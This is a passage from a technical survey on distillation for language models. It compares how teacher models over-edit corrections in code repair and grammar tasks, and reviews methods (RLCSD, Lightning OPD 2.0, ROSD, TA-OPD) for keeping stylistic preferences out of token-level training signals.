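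GPT-4-turbo was arguably following its instructions when it added remarks about culinary capitals. The prompt was to improve the answer minimally and copy the parts it didn't correct, but also to make the answer "clearer, more correct, and more engaging", and the remarks are an attempt to be engaging. The example is therefore good evidence that the word "minimally" doesn't override a request for better style. It is only weak evidence that a teacher would add such flourishes if instructed only to correct the answer.

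The student may have learned to write some of the added prose. With DPO, training on the revisions lengthened the student's answers by 966 characters, compared with 341 for training on pairs of its own answers. With D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' own training objective, the increases were nearly equal, at 520 and 484 characters.

The revisions were still useful for training. On one version of MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers, the best student trained on revisions gained 7.65 points, while the best trained on GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers gained 2.45. On a later version, the gains were 5.95 and 5.05. Each figure is the best of 18 checkpoints on the test itself, so all four are probably too high, and the smaller gap could easily be chance. CLAIR also trains on whole answers, so its students can benefit from a target close to their own answer even when half the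 edits are stylistic. A token-level penalty would lower the probability of every word those stylistic edits replaced.

### Code repair with and without the instruction

Code offers a cleaner test because a researcher who plants a bug in a working program knows the smallest repair in advance. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two bugs in each of 400 short Python functions. One version of their prompt ended "Fix and complete my function." The other continued "but keep as much of the original code as possible."

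They measured the needless part of each successful repair as

$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

where $C$ is the buggy program, $M$ the model's repair and $G$ the known smallest repair. The distance $d$ is the Levenshtein distance in tokens divided by the length of the longer program. The smallest repairs changed one or two tokens in nearly all cases, and $d(G,C)$ averaged 0.017.

| Model | Excess, plain request | Excess, with the clause | Tests passed, plain | Tests passed, with the clause |
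|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.438 | 0.228 | 71.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 0.299 | 0.159 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, high reasoning effort | 0.265 | 0.218 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.070 | 0.056 | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| Average of 50 model settings | 0.195 | 0.131 | 81.5% | 83.7% |

The instruction to make minimal edits reduced excess editing in all 50 settings, by a third on average, and the repairs became slightly more reliable.

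Asking for minimal edits made the repairs smaller but changed their make-up much less. With the plain request, the average repair had a distance of about 0.212, of which 0.017 (8%) was necessary. With the minimal-edit clause, the distance was 0.148, of which 11% was necessary. These shares are rough because they divide one average by another and heavy rewriters dominate both. Valid alternative fixes also count as excess. When a person checked 100 successful repairs with high excess, 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternatives and four were unclear. Even so, if a program turned these repairs into token-level penalties, most of the penalties would fall on code that worked.

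Few of these needless edits are as minor as swapping a synonym. Among 530 heavily edited repairs, 64% added checks or fallbacks that the task did not require, and 63% solved the task from scratch instead of patching the existing code. In one case, a one-line change would have fixed the bug, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. The equivalent in mathematics would be a teacher model replacing a sound but unusual method with its own.

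Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, measured how much needless editing remains when models are told to make minimal edits. They planted up to four single-line bugs in a program and tested nine models. They define precision as the share of a model's changed lines that help to fix a bug, allowing two extra lines per bug. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best at 71.8%. GPT-5.1-Codex scored 39.7%, although 76% of its programs passed the tests. These figures somewhat exaggerate needless editing, because failed attempts to fix a real bug also lower precision and because Chai and colleagues removed the programs that most models had repaired perfectly.

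The teachers in FIGA, RLMEC and TLCR are older than most of these models. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4, which also wrote TLCR's edits, with a sentence added to the prompt asking for minimal changes to the buggy code. Readers can calculate from the paper's results how many of each model's correct repairs changed no more lines than the reference repair did.

| Model | Python, plain | Python, with the sentence | Verilog, plain | Verilog, with the sentence |
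|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62% | 72% | 3% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49% | 69% | 34% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70% | 76% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 63% | 63% | 74% | 77% |

The sentence asking for small edits helped the two commercial models far more than the small ones, which matters for systems whose teacher is a frozen copy of a small student. In one case it also made results worse, lowering GPT-4's success rate on Verilog from 69.5% to 56.0%. Asking for small edits can therefore produce repairs that are small but wrong, and RLMEC's algorithm does not filter these out.

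### Grammar correction

Grammar correction researchers have dealt with this problem for longer and call it overcorrection. Human annotators have corrected the errors in essays by language learners, so an edit that matches none of their corrections is probably needless, although it may instead be a valid alternative or a failed attempt to fix an error.

Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, gave seven models 4,384 such sentences. The plain prompt was to fix all grammatical and spelling errors. The minimal-edit prompt required precise edits and banned paraphrasing and stylistic changes, which is far more explicit than RLMEC's single sentence. Another version added eight worked examples. The following counts, calculated from the published precision and recall, are per 100 corrections that the annotators made.

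| Model and prompt | Edits that match the annotators' | Other edits | Share that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, plain | 47 | 57 | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, minimal edits | 28 | 21 | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B, minimal edits and examples | 30 | 22 | 58% |
| A frontier model, plain | 51 | 38 | 58% |
| The same, minimal edits | 31 | 13 | 70% |
| The same, minimal edits and examples | 41 | 21 | 66% |

The instruction halved the number of edits in both models. It removed about two thirds of the needless edits but also about 40% of the good ones, so the share of good edits rose by only 11 to 13 points. The models seem to have become more cautious in general and only modestly better at distinguishing errors from clumsy phrasing. Across all seven models, the instruction lowered recall by 6 to 22 points.

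Asking a model to avoid both unnecessary changes and insufficient edits doesn't necessarily help. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) tested a prompt that gave this instruction and marked the changes that an overcorrecting system and a cautious one had proposed for each sentence, but overall performance fell.

A teacher model correcting mathematics with a reference solution should miss fewer errors than a model correcting grammar without one. It is also easier to distinguish a wrong number from clumsy phrasing than to distinguish bad grammar from clumsy phrasing. But the teacher could drift towards the reference's wording as well as its own. None of the code or grammar experiments gave the model a reference, so they can't show which effect is larger.

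### Undoing the edits

For mathematics, a direct test would be to undo each of the teacher's edits separately and check whether the answer becomes wrong again. Let $E$ be the set of edits that turns the student's wrong answer into a correct rewrite, and let $y_S$ be the student's answer with only the edits in $S$ applied. An edit $e$ is corrective if $y_{E \setminus \{e\}}$, the rewrite without that edit, is wrong. If it is still correct, $e$ is stylistic, or at least unnecessary.

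The result depends on what counts as wrong. In the apple problem, the teacher that changed only the numbers replaced 8 with 9 in two places.

| Edit undone | Resulting text | Verifier of the final answer | Check of every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 9 | 15 - 6 = 8. The answer is 9. | Right | Wrong |
| The last 9 | 15 - 6 = 9. The answer is 8. | Wrong | Wrong |
| Both | 15 - 6 = 8. The answer is 8. | Wrong | Wrong |

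A verifier that checks only the final answer would classify the edit that fixes the actual mistake as stylistic and the edit that fixes its consequence as necessary. The test therefore needs a verifier that also checks the working. A program can check the equations in school arithmetic, but a proof or a geometry solution would need a person or a strong model.

If every step is checked, both edits are corrective, and they are also linked. Undoing only one leaves a text that contradicts itself or contains a false equation, and undoing both restores the student's original mistake. The test can show that the two edits belong together, but finding out which 8 came first requires looking at the order of the steps.

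The reworded correction, which made ten edits, shows why some edits have to be undone in groups. It replaced "The answer is" with "So he has". Undoing only the first of these substitutions gives "The he has 9", which a checker might reject as ungrammatical. Undoing all three gives "The answer is 9", which is fine, so the group is stylistic. The edits that introduced "starts with", "hands out" and "leaving" are stylistic too. Eight of the ten edits are therefore unnecessary, and only the two changes to numbers remain.

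Undoing edits in groups also identifies corrections that can substitute for each other. Suppose the teacher changes both numbers and adds "So he has 9" at the end, and the verifier takes the last number in the text as the answer. The last number is still 9 if only the change in "The answer is 9" is undone, or if only the new sentence is deleted. Each edit therefore looks unnecessary when tested alone, but undoing both makes the answer wrong.

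Testing every combination of edits soon becomes impractical. Ten edits have 1,024 subsets, and 39 edits, about the average for FIGA's revisions, have more than 500 billion. A practical version would go through the edits phrase by phrase, restore the student's wording wherever the answer stays right, and repeat until nothing more can be restored. Undoing any one of the remaining phrase edits would then make the answer wrong. A smaller set of edits might still exist, because the result can depend on the order in which the phrases are tested.

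Chai and colleagues already do something close to this with code, using unit tests in place of the step checker. For each bug, they search subsets of the model's changed lines for the smallest set that still passes the tests. They also try reverting only part of each multi-line bug in their benchmark, and keep the bug only if every partial repair they try fails.

An experiment could settle the question for mathematics by having one teacher correct the same wrong answers with and without the minimal-edit instruction. The experimenter would then report the number of edits, the share that are necessary (undoing them makes the answer wrong again), and the share of rewrites that are right. The same data could test minimal-edit distillation, which writes no correction but uses a mask that keeps roughly 2% of tokens. The experimenter would count how many of those tokens fall on necessary edits.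 Open-ended chat is harder to test because its answers are seldom simply right or wrong, so a judge's preference would have to replace the correctness check.

### Ways to enforce small edits

The easiest improvement is to make the request more specific. Zhu and colleagues tried several wordings on Qwen3-14B. The last column again compares the average size of the smallest repairs with that of the model's repairs.

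| Instruction | Tests passed | Excess distance | Necessary share of the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 0.123 | 12% |
| Keep as much of the code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 | 19% |
| Find the bug, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 | 25% |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 | 33% |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 | 41% |

The wording of the minimal-edit instruction made more difference than whether the prompt included one. A numerical limit worked best, but it happened to suit this benchmark, where no bug needed more than two changed lines. In mathematics, a three-line limit would leave enough room to fix an arithmetic slip but not a solution that used the wrong method from the start.

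Worked examples, such as the hand-made ones in RLMEC's prompt, are another way to show the teacher what "minimal" means. In Karpo and Chernodub's tests, examples mostly helped models find errors they had left uncorrected, and the frontier model in the table made more needless edits with examples than without. But those examples were ordinary training pairs, and examples chosen for their small edits may do more to keep the teacher's edits minimal.

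A program can also discard corrections after the teacher has written them. CLAIR rejects revisions that change the length of the answer too much. This catches cases where the teacher did the wrong task, but it misses rewording that barely changes the length. The reworded apple answer has ten edits but is only two tokens longer than the original. Edit distance would be a better criterion. The program could sample several corrections, discard the wrong ones and choose the one closest to the student's text.

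This filter can select a bad correction when the verifier checks only the final answer. In the apple problem, the smallest edit that passes changes the last 8 to a 9 and leaves "15 - 6 = 8" in place. That edit has a distance of 1, while correcting the subtraction as well gives a distance of 2, so the filter would select the first. The student would then be penalized for the final 8, which is consistent with its subtraction, but not for the subtraction error itself. A strict limit would also discard long corrections of answers that needed them, which would skew the training data towards small mistakes.

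*Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto et al., 2026) filters individual edits instead of whole corrections. It samples several corrections from one model and keeps only the edits that enough of them share. The method scored well across ten prompts, with little variation. Like TLCR's classifier, it should remove inconsistent rewording but not rewording that a teacher consistently prefers.

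In RLMEC's equations, the rewriter changes nothing before the first wrong step. If a program enforced this by copying the earlier text, the rewriter couldn't introduce "starts with" and "hands out" into the opening sentence about Tom's apples. The reworded correction would then penalise five of the student's tokens instead of eight, but three of the five would still be stylistic, because the rule doesn't limit rewording after the error. The rule protects the most text when the mistake comes late, and it depends on correctly identifying the first wrong step.

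The remaining option is to train the rewriter to make small edits. Fine-tuning is the established approach in grammar correction. According to Karpo and Chernodub, the best fine-tuned single model comes from *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (Staruch and colleagues, 2025), which gradually raised the share of training sentences that needed no change. Prompting now does almost as well. With an optimised prompt and several sentences per request, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.32 on a standard test, against 78.70 for the fine-tuned model.

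In code repair, training a model to make small edits had a larger effect than asking for them. Ke and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with GRPO on correctness alone. Its success rate on Python rose from 86% to 90%, but the share of its correct repairs that were no larger than the reference fell from 70% to 53%. When they added a penalty for larger edits among the correct repairs, the success rate was 91% and the share was 90%. On Verilog, the share was 12% without the penalty and 99% with it. The decline under a correctness-only reward is a concern when choosing a teacher, since many of today's strongest reasoning models have had a lot of that kind of training.

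Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to make small repairs, and tested it on both the kinds of bugs it had seen in training and new kinds.

| Training | Familiar bugs fixed | Excess distance | New bugs fixed | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the smallest repairs | 93.2% | 0.002 | 45.8% | −0.008 |
| Copying its own smallest successful repairs | 78.2% | 0.100 | 78.0% | 0.107 |
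| DPO, smallest against largest repair | 75.2% | 0.021 | 78.7% | 0.092 |
| Reinforcement learning with an edit penalty | 80.2% | 0.046 | 78.2% | 0.050 |

The reinforcement learning reward was $0.1 - E$ for a repair that passed the tests and −0.2 for one that failed, so a working repair with an excess $E$ above 0.3 scored worse than a broken one. Of the four methods, reinforcement learning gave the best results on new bugs and was the only one that did not reduce the model's general coding ability.

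RLMEC's rewriter learned by copying a teacher's small corrections, an approach closest to the method that failed on unfamiliar bugs. The risk is smaller for RLMEC than this similarity suggests, because its rewriter corrects the same student whose mistakes it trained on. If the student keeps changing, a rewriter trained with a reward that penalizes edits would probably do better. In mathematics, that reward would need to include a check on every step, or the rewriter would learn to change only the final answer.

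## Other ways to keep style out of a teacher's token scores

Minimal-edit distillation depends on the teacher following its prompt, but measurements of over-editing suggest that teachers do so only partly. Three other methods from 2026 also reduce the influence of style. RLCSD compares teachers given different hints, Lightning OPD 2.0 subtracts the part of a token's score that recurs across answers, and ROSD ignores everything before the first mistake. Ablations support all three. They came out before minimal-edit distillation, but Ye and colleagues did not include them in their main results, so there is no direct comparison.

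### RLCSD: a correct hint against wrong ones

*RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) starts from self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the student with a hint in its prompt, usually a complete correct solution. The hint gives the teacher the answer, but it also changes the teacher's style, making it less likely to write "Wait" or check its work.

To measure this, Pan and colleagues used word lists to separate task tokens, such as digits and operators, from style tokens, such as connectives and punctuation. On maths problems, the hint shifted the log-probability of style tokens by an average of 0.263, compared with 0.083 for task tokens. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) cites a similar finding, that much of such a teacher's signal falls on stopwords and punctuation.

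RLCSD scores each token by the difference between two kinds of hint:

$$e_t = \log \frac{p^+_t}{\big(p^-_{1,t} + \dots + p^-_{K,t}\big)/K}$$

Here $p^+_t$ is the probability the teacher assigns to the student's token after reading a correct solution. Each $p^-_{k,t}$ is the probability it assigns to that token after reading one of $K=4$ wrong answers the student gave to the same question. The prompt presents every hint, right or wrong, as correct, so the effect of having a solution to read should be similar in both cases and largely cancel. With one wrong hint that makes the same mistake as the student, two tokens of the apple answer might score as follows.

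| Token | Student | Teacher, correct hint | Teacher, wrong hint | Score from correct hint alone | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 8, after "15 - 6 =" | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.90 | −3.40 | −3.81 |

If the wrong hint had reached 7 instead, the teacher might also give the 8 a probability of 0.02, and the contrast would not reveal the error. RLCSD therefore averages over several wrong hints. When Pan and colleagues used only the least similar wrong hint, the average contrast had the wrong sign for 51% of wrong answers. With several randomly chosen hints, the figure was under 8%.

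Wording that differs between the hints doesn't cancel. Suppose the correct solution uses "hands out" and the wrong one "gives away", and the teacher's probability for "gives" is 0.10 with the correct hint and 0.80 with the wrong one. The contrast is then −2.08, a larger penalty than the −1.39 from the correct hint alone. This could easily happen in the main experiments, where the correct hints come from the dataset and the wrong ones from the student.

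Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) also argue, in general terms, that the teachers' habits cancel only as far as the teachers share them (*On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*). In one experiment, the student learned to group anagrams from hints that included its own earlier thinking, and its thinking grew from about 6,000 tokens to 12,800. When they removed the earlier thinking from both hints, the student's thinking shrank to about 1,200 tokens, so the form of the hints clearly still affected the student.

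RLCSD uses the contrast to adjust GRPO's advantage. It adjusts only the 20% to 30% of tokens whose contrast is strong enough, limits each adjustment to ±0.5, and never reverses the advantage's sign. In a wrong answer with an advantage of −1, the 8 would get about −1.5, while harmless words like "gives" would keep GRPO's ordinary penalty of −1.

Pan and colleagues trained four models on mathematics and on logic puzzles about knights, who tell the truth, and knaves, who lie. The table gives average accuracies. "Routing" is Li and colleagues' method, which sends only wrong answers to the teacher.

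| Model | Maths, GRPO | Maths, routing | Maths, RLCSD | Logic, GRPO | Logic, routing | Logic, RLCSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.1 | 50.5 | 56.5 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.0 | 76.7 | 78.4 | 63.1 | 64.2 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.6 | 76.9 | 79.1 | 66.0 | 66.4 | 69.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 79.0 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 61.2 | 60.8 | 66.1 |

The gains over GRPO are substantial on logic. On mathematics they are at most 1.4 points on three small competitions, which is weak evidence of any advantage there.

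The evidence for the contrast itself is stronger. With only the correct hint, Qwen3-4B scored 74.8 on mathematics and 61.5 on logic, below GRPO on both. Adding the wrong hints raised these scores by 3.6 and 6.7 points. The same change helped two other self-distillation methods less, by 1.0 and 1.4 points on mathematics and by less than a point on logic.

Baumann and colleagues also tested whether the scores need to fall on particular tokens, training on the contrast alone, without GRPO. Shuffling the scores within each answer cut training accuracy on the anagram task after 50 steps from 85.5% to 62.2%, and giving every token the answer's average score produced no improvement.

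RLCSD needs both a right and a wrong answer from the student to the same question, so it provides no training signal when every attempt fails. Minimal-edit distillation can use those failures, but it needs a reference solution. RLCSD can instead use a correct answer by the student as its hint, and it doesn't need a larger teacher. Its extra teacher passes add little time, since all the scoring took 14 of the 892 seconds in a training step.

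RLCSD also keeps the student's answer that it is scoring out of the teacher's prompt, because including it makes the teacher overconfident about the answer's tokens. Including it lowered Qwen3-4B's average scores by 1.6 points on mathematics and 4.5 on logic. Minimal-edit distillation, by contrast, deliberately includes the answer and relies on its sign mask to discard the copied tokens.

### Lightning OPD 2.0: subtracting a teacher's habits

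Contrasting hints doesn't help with an ordinary larger teacher, which has no hint to vary, but style matters there too. Pan and colleagues distilled a small base model from two 4-billion-parameter teachers. The instruction-tuned teacher was better at mathematics, averaging 34.9 against 32.5, but its student reached only 15.7, compared with 20.7 for the other teacher's student. The instruction-tuned teacher differed most from the student on words such as "The" and "Therefore" and on layout, while the other teacher's largest differences were mainly on digits and symbols.

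*Lightning OPD 2.0* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026) traces the problem to the student's earlier fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning examples came from a model other than the teacher, the student picks up that model's habits, and the teacher gives them lower scores. This can happen even when both models belong to the same family. In the experiments, a 30B Qwen3 teacher scored two students: a 4B model fine-tuned on Qwen3-8B's answers and an 8B model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's.

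The method assumes that habits recur from one answer to the next, whereas mistakes depend on the problem. The student answers each training question once, and both models score every token. The disagreement $d_t$ is the teacher's log-probability minus that of the student before distillation. One lookup table then stores the average disagreement for each token in the vocabulary. Another stores the average for tokens at a similar position in the answer and with a similar probability under the student. The corrected disagreement is

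$$d_t^* = d_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(m_{\mathrm{token}} + m_{\mathrm{context}}\big)$$

where $m_{\mathrm{token}}$ and $m_{\mathrm{context}}$ are the entries from the two tables. The entries always come from answers to other questions, so an answer can't influence its own correction.

Suppose an ordinary teacher's disagreement is −0.98 on the harmless word "gives" and −4.09 on the wrong 8. If the averages are −0.9 for "gives", −0.1 for 8 and −0.5 for each context, the corrected values are −0.28 and −3.79. The correction removes most of the penalty on "gives" but little of the penalty on the error.

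Unlike TLCR's classifier, this method removes the teacher's consistent preferences, but it can also remove legitimate objections. For example, if a student habitually writes "≈" where the problem calls for an exact value, the tables will count much of the teacher's disapproval as style.

| Training | Maths, 4B | Code, 4B | Maths, 8B | Code, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student at the start | 48.3 | 32.6 | 73.6 | 54.9 |
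| Distillation without the subtraction | 48.6 | 34.3 | 73.6 | 57.1 |
| Distillation with the subtraction | 51.7 | 35.7 | 74.6 | 58.5 |

The last two rows share the same answers, teacher scores and training budget, so comparing them isolates the effect of the subtraction unusually well. Both tables seem to contribute. On the 2024 AIME competition, the 4B student scored 59.6% with neither table, 61.3% with the token table, 61.5% with the context table and 63.5% with both. For the 8B student, each table alone raised the AIME score but slightly lowered the score on another competition.

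It is less certain that the gain comes from removing style. The student wrote the answers, so it usually gives their tokens higher probabilities than the teacher does, which makes the average disagreement negative. Subtracting averages therefore also centres the scores near zero, a standard way to reduce noise in reinforcement learning. A run that subtracted the same overall average from every token would show how much centring helps by itself.

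Wu and colleagues show that the correction brings the scores closer to those of Qwen3-8B, the model whose habits the 4B student had learned. The share of tokens on which the two sets of scores differed by more than 1 fell from 8.1% to 3.9%.

Lightning OPD 2.0 needs no reference solutions, verifier or edit prompt, and the teacher can do all its scoring before training starts. But it needs a large collection of scored answers to fill its tables, whereas minimal-edit scoring can assess a single answer. It also doesn't use any information about which answers are wrong. The two methods could be combined by subtracting each token's usual score from the minimal-edit teacher's score before applying the sign mask.

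### ROSD: reflecting on the first mistake

ROSD (Reflective On-policy Self-Distillation) limits which parts of an answer the teacher's preferences can affect. Zhao, Ma and colleagues, who developed it, had Claude Opus 5 mark the first wrong sentence in answers to science questions, then measured how far a teacher given a correct solution diverged from the student. In biology, the average divergence per token was 0.98 before the error and 0.89 in the wrong sentence. Physics and materials science showed the same pattern, so the teacher's influence was stronger on text that was still correct than on the first error.

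ROSD first prompts the model to compare its wrong answer with its shortest correct answer to the same question. The model must quote the sentence where the reasoning first fails and explain the mistake. A frozen copy of the model then acts as the teacher, with the explanation in its prompt instead of the full solution. ROSD distils only the part of the wrong answer from the quoted sentence onward. If a program can't find the quotation in the wrong answer, ROSD distils the whole answer.

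For the apple answer, the quotation should be "15 - 6 = 8". This protects the sentence about Tom from rewording, but not "The answer is 8". ROSD will also distil harmless words after the error, and the final 8, which only repeats the error.

The experiments cover four sciences and software tool use. This table gives the average accuracy over these five tasks, including ablations that change what the teacher reads and which tokens count. The version in which the teacher reads a whole solution and all tokens count is the self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues.

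| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.9 | 72.0 | 52.7 |
| Whole solution, all tokens | 67.0 | 72.5 | 50.3 |
| Whole solution, from the first error | 67.6 | 70.5 | 51.0 |
| Explanation, all tokens | 69.7 | 72.3 | 52.3 |
| ROSD: explanation, from the first error | 72.8 | 73.5 | 53.4 |

When the teacher's prompt contains an explanation, starting training at the first error adds 3.1 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.1 each for Qwen3-8B and Llama. When the prompt contains a whole solution instead, starting there adds less than a point for two of the models and lowers the third's score by two points. Replacing the solution with an explanation adds 2.4 to 5.3 points when training starts at the first error. When training uses all tokens, the same change adds 2.7 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.0 for Llama but slightly lowers Qwen3-8B's score. These results suggest that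 training on the right tokens can't make up for putting poorly chosen information in the teacher's prompt, though four of the five test sets have fewer than 100 questions.

The ROSD experiments included no training on mathematics, but they did include tests of the science and tool-use models on AIME 2024. The GRPO student beat the ROSD student on that test in nine of ten comparisons, and it had the higher average across unfamiliar subjects in all ten. ROSD transferred better than ordinary self-distillation, but these results give no reason to prefer it to a verifier reward for mathematics.

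Like RLCSD, ROSD needs a mixture of right and wrong attempts. It must also generate an explanation of up to 4,000 tokens for every answer, and it depends on a small model's ability to diagnose its own mistakes. Minimal-edit scoring doesn't need these explanations and can mark separate errors without marking the text between them. But it needs an outside reference solution, while ROSD uses the student's own answers and a verifier.

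### Which disagreements a student can learn from

Even a justified correction may be out of a student's reach. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable*, measure this by how much of the teacher's probability falls on tokens that the student already considers plausible:

$$C_t = \sum_{v \in S_t} \pi_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The set $S_t$ contains the student's 16 most likely next tokens. If the student is about equally likely to write 8 or 9 and the teacher favors 9, $C_t$ is close to 1 and a small update can fix the error. $C_t$ is close to 0 when the teacher favors a token that the student would almost never write. The method, TA-OPD, rescales $C_t$ and the size of the disagreement, multiplies them, and trains only on the tokens with the highest products.

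To test the idea, Wang and colleagues used a fixed set of unfinished answers to measure how much closer the student moved to the teacher during training. Disagreement over the student's plausible tokens predicted this progress about twice as strongly as disagreement over other tokens. Training on the top 10% of tokens beat training on all of them by 2.5, 3.2 and 1.9 points in three teacher–student pairs, averaged over six benchmarks, and tied in a fourth.

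When the teacher and student prefer different tokens, the teacher's choice may usually be one the student already ranks highly. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the two preferred different tokens at 14% of positions in maths answers, and that the teacher's choice was the student's second or third at about 63% of the positions examined.

But a disagreement that a student can learn from may still be stylistic. "Hands" could easily be the student's second choice after "gives", and TA-OPD would count the teacher's preference for it as highly learnable. Wu and colleagues compared TA-OPD with Lightning OPD 2.0 using a teacher whose habits differed from the student's. On mathematics, the 4B student started at 48.3 and scored 45.6 after training with TA-OPD and 51.7 with Lightning OPD 2.0. The gap was only 0.7 points for the 8B student. Wu and colleagues had to adapt TA-OPD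 to a fixed set of answers, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

Other disagreements depend on information the student lacks. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) describes a teacher whose prompt includes an outline of the reasoning that the student can't see. At points of strong disagreement, the researchers let the teacher continue from the student's token. Some continuations began to correct an error, but others referred explicitly to the outline. The paper concludes that the teacher's guidance introduced shortcuts more than it corrected errors.

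Minimal-edit distillation partly avoids this problem, because the description in its teacher's prompt contains only what a student could in principle read from the diagram. The reference solution is a greater risk, because a student too weak to derive a step may learn to assert it without justifying it.
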